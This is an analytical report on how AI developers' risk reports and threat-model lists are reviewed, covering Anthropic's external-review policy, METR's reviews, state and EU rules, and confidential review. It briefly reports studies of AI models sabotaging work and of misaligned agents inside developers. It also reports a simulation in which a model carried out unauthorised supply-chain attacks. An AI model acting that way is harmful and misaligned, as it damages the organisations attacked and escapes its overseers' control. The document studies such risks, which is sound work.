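At Anthropic, staff experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, are normally told of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which adds many potential critics, but they all work for the company whose models it assesses.

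### When Anthropic has to call in outsiders

Of these companies, Anthropic has the most detailed rules on external review. Since February 2026, its policy has required at least one outside reviewer for a Risk Report if the report both covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and omits so much from its public version that readers can't judge the conclusion.

Neither condition concerns cyberattacks. Suppose Anthropic developed a model that could shut down a power grid but could not replace the company's researchers. The policy would not require external review of the report on that model, however much of the report Anthropic redacted.

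On 29 April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review of any Risk Report or part of one. The reviewers Anthropic selects need the Trust's approval, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. This matters for cybersecurity because the Trust doesn't have to wait for a model that can automate research. The Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

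Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers address the obvious conflicts of interest. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. The people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish any concerns.

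Under the policy, reviewers should assess whether the report contains enough information and strong reasoning, whether they disagree with its key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. Their task doesn't explicitly include checking for missing threats. They could still point one out, since each report must give Anthropic's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic said it covered a small number of "particularly salient" risks.

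The table of thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but has no row for cyberattacks by people using a model. A reviewer could check every argument about the listed threats without considering the hospital scenario. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticised the August report for leaving cyber out of its core threat models and thought the Trust should at least request a review next time. Outsiders can make this criticism because the public text shows that a whole category is missing, but they can't object to a missing stage in an attack path that Anthropic hasn't published.

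Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. By design, this reviewer doesn't judge the substance, so Anthropic could pass with a poor list of threats if it published its report on time, with the required sections and approvals.

### A published review that disputed a threat model

Anthropic tried out the review process with METR before any model met the conditions for compulsory review. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found several weaknesses in its reasoning.

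METR's next review examined the threat model more closely. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

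According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have had to tick the same box. Even if all 16 employees had chosen that answer, the result would not have shown that the risk was very low.

Five of them at first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, but METR noted that the company had singled out the people whose answers implied more risk. Afterwards, 15 respondents put the chance below 50% and one had never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone. But a self-assessment can lean towards reassurance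 even when nobody is dishonest, because staff look harder at the answers that surprise them.

METR also found a scenario that the argument did not cover. Anthropic had argued that the model could not do *all* the work of AI research. METR replied that a model might do the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, and that this could speed up AI progress enough to create the same dangers. A cyber threat modeller would make a similar mistake by ruling out a fully automated attack on the hospital but overlooking criminals who do the easy stages themselves.

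Anthropic's policy already counted a doubling in the speed of AI progress as one way to cross the threshold. An outsider noticed that this danger was missing from the argument even though it was on Anthropic's list.

METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests and months of people using Opus 4.6 without any public report of it automating a key field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. This is one reason to read more of a review than its verdict, since someone who saw only that METR agreed would think that Anthropic had made its case.

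Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automated research in other fields. In its review, METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an argument that dangerous automation would reach AI research before it reached fields such as cybersecurity. METR did not investigate the point deeply because it lacked the relevant expertise. Its reviews are the most thorough published examination of any developer's threat models, but they do not assess the cyber scenarios.

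A reviewer who only reads a developer's documents can miss problems, as an incident involving another part of the February report shows. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its filters against biological weapons, and it raised its earlier estimate of the risk. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) put the gap at eleven months. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, but it might not have found the gap even if it had, because Anthropic hadn't noticed the problem and so couldn't have described it. A reviewer would have had to inspect Anthropic's systems to find it.

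METR has also assessed risks without starting from a company's report. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject proved relevant a few months later, when the Hugging Face incident involved agents inside a developer. The assessment did not cover criminals using a model, so it could not test most of the scenarios in the companies' cyber catalogues.

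### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules build on the companies' own frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They also keep the frameworks' central feature, which is that the developer writes the list.

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, lets the state's attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. The developer must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, but it can decide how much outside assessment to have. In the document it wrote to meet this law, OpenAI says it "may" consult independent evaluators.

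The law does limit the developer's freedom over the list by naming several kinds of catastrophic risk itself. An official could compare these with a framework, as the previous section did with OpenAI's. But these kinds are too broad to help anyone find a missing stage or a second way into the hospital.

The European code of practice, published in July 2025, sets more detailed rules for how developers choose scenarios. Signatories must identify risks through a structured process and always consider four: cyber offence, chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same four categories. For each risk, signatories must write scenarios appropriate in number and detail. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find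 suitable evaluators after a proper search.

These evaluators test the model but don't necessarily judge the scenarios. An evaluator could find that a model fails every task on a simulated hospital network and have no duty to point out that the network lacks the doctors' login software. The European Commission's AI Office, which receives the developer's reports, has more room to question the scenarios because of the word "appropriate". Its officials could ask why a company wrote three cyber scenarios and not six. They may also see more than the public does, since OpenAI's published framework only summarizes the one it keeps for the European code.

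Illinois will require audits from 2028. Whether an auditor can object to a missing scenario depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the standard is the developer's own framework, the auditor can report that the developer skipped a test it had promised, but has no basis for objecting to a scenario the developer never promised to consider. If the auditor has to judge whether the framework is adequate for preventing severe harm, the auditor can report a missing scenario. That judgment is much harder to make, because two competent auditors could disagree about which scenarios are serious.

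The table sorts the main arrangements by the questions they reach. The entries are judgements about their wording and purpose.

| Arrangement | Own rules followed? | Tests sound? | Safeguards work? | List adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts at Meta and OpenAI | Not their role | If the company asks | If the company asks | If the company asks |
| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Yes | No | No | No |
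| Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports | In part | Yes | Yes | Only if the reviewer raises it |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Yes | Developer decides | Developer decides | Only for broad kinds of danger |
| European code of practice | Yes | Yes | In part | Officials could ask |

### What outsiders find

Outsiders without a formal role can find weaknesses in a list by testing a model for something that its developer's thresholds don't mention. The UK's AI Security Institute did this when it measured how often GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder reaches organisations by tampering with software or a service they rely on.

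Such behaviour can get worse while a model's Critical rating stays the same, because the rating covers only ability. A simulation can't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, since the designers choose the situation and the temptations. But the finding that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models did is more informative, because all the models faced the same temptations.

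Testing by outsiders can also expose a missing scenario, even if they never see the developer's confidential list. If an outsider shows that a model does something dangerous, the developer has to explain where its framework covers that behaviour. But the outsiders also have to think of the behaviour first.

Other researchers grade the written frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and nearly all the companies lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%.

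Such a score measures what a company has published. Meta withholds the steps within its scenarios, so a grader can't assess them. A company could score poorly despite excellent private threat modelling, or score well because its framework is well written. Several companies have also rewritten their frameworks since that study. The finding about unknown risks is still useful because it concerns how a company extends the list, which it can describe without revealing how to carry out an attack.

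### Access, speed and commercial interest

Developers have good arguments for assessing themselves. They can examine a model during training, read its reasoning, and see how people misuse their products. They can also act quickly, as OpenAI did when it announced its concerns about Astra within a day.

Outside review takes much longer. METR formally began reviewing the section on automated research on 6 March 2026 and published the review nine weeks later, on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report nor the review covered. A review that takes this long is too late to inform the decision to release the model under review, though it can improve the next assessment.

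The speed matters less for the list than for the tests, because a new model needs new tests, while a list of attacks on hospitals and banks remains mostly valid from one model to the next. Reviewers could therefore examine the list between releases, when nobody is waiting for their answer. If they found a gap, the developer could have a test ready for the next model.

The main argument against self-assessment is that the developer has money at stake. Adding a scenario to the catalogue may lead to expensive tests, a delayed release or safeguards that annoy customers, while leaving it out has no immediate downside for the developer. With a launch three weeks away, executives may sincerely find the arguments against a doubtful scenario persuasive. The developer has some reason to look for dangers, since it would lose money and reputation if its model contributed to a disaster, but other people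 would bear most of the harm.

Secrecy makes a developer's list of scenarios harder to correct. A developer that withholds the steps of its scenarios for security reasons also shields its choices from criticism, and outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is for security and how much is to avoid criticism.

Outside reviewers may share the developer's assumptions, particularly in a field this small. OpenAI says its approach draws on a proposal for responsible scaling policies that METR introduced. METR has been willing to criticise a company's reasoning, but it may be less likely to question the basic design of frameworks it helped to inspire. A specialist in bank fraud or industrial control systems would bring different assumptions, but might need a lot of help to understand the model.

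Reviewers also depend on the developer for access. METR's agreement with Anthropic required it to submit its review of the February report to the company before publication. Anthropic could veto the review, although METR could tell people it was doing one. Anthropic did not use the veto and made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto. Even an unused veto can matter, because a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften criticism without being asked. The published review was critical enough to suggest that this was not a large problem here.

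Each additional reader of a detailed scenario could leak it. This is a strong reason to limit who sees the details, but it doesn't justify letting only the developer see them.

### Checking a list without publishing it

Confidential review partly addresses both concerns. A developer can show the full scenarios to a few reviewers, who can publish their conclusions without the dangerous steps. Anthropic's policy already has a version of this for redactions. The external reviewer sees the redacted material and reports whether the omissions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to a disagreement. The same reviewer could also say publicly whether they found a serious scenario that the developer had not considered.

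Reviewers should write their own list before they read the developer's catalogue. If they start with the catalogue, they could easily underestimate what it leaves out, as the people in the car experiment did.

Suppose the reviewers list 18 serious scenarios, nine of which also appear in the developer's catalogue. When they ask about the other nine, the developer uses dated records to show that it had considered and rejected six. It had never thought of the remaining three. This breakdown is more informative than an estimate based on the overlap alone, because it separates the developer's disagreements about priorities from the scenarios it missed. The developer can defend its six exclusions, and it needs to start work on the other three.

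The developer could publish its reasons for rejecting scenarios. For example, it could say that it left out ransomware against small companies because the losses build up slowly and police can respond. This would reveal nothing useful to a criminal, but an economist could dispute it, perhaps with evidence that losses would reach billions of dollars before the police made many arrests. Meta's four criteria come close, but they give only general reasons why a danger might not qualify.

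The three scenarios nobody at the company had thought of need more careful disclosure. The reviewers could publish how many they found and describe the kind of target in general terms, but give the details only to the developer, the owners of the vulnerable systems and a government body. In Britain, that body could be the AI Security Institute. Meta already works with government officials on certain kinds of catastrophe.

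None of this works if the developer can choose friendly reviewers, suppress the result or ignore it. Anthropic's rules require the Trust to approve the reviewers and call for their findings to be public, but they don't oblige Anthropic to add a scenario that the reviewers consider missing, or to explain publicly why it won't. Requiring a developer to reply publicly within, say, 60 days would still leave the decision with the developer. If an attack later followed the path the reviewers had described, everyone could read the developer's stated reason for leaving it out.
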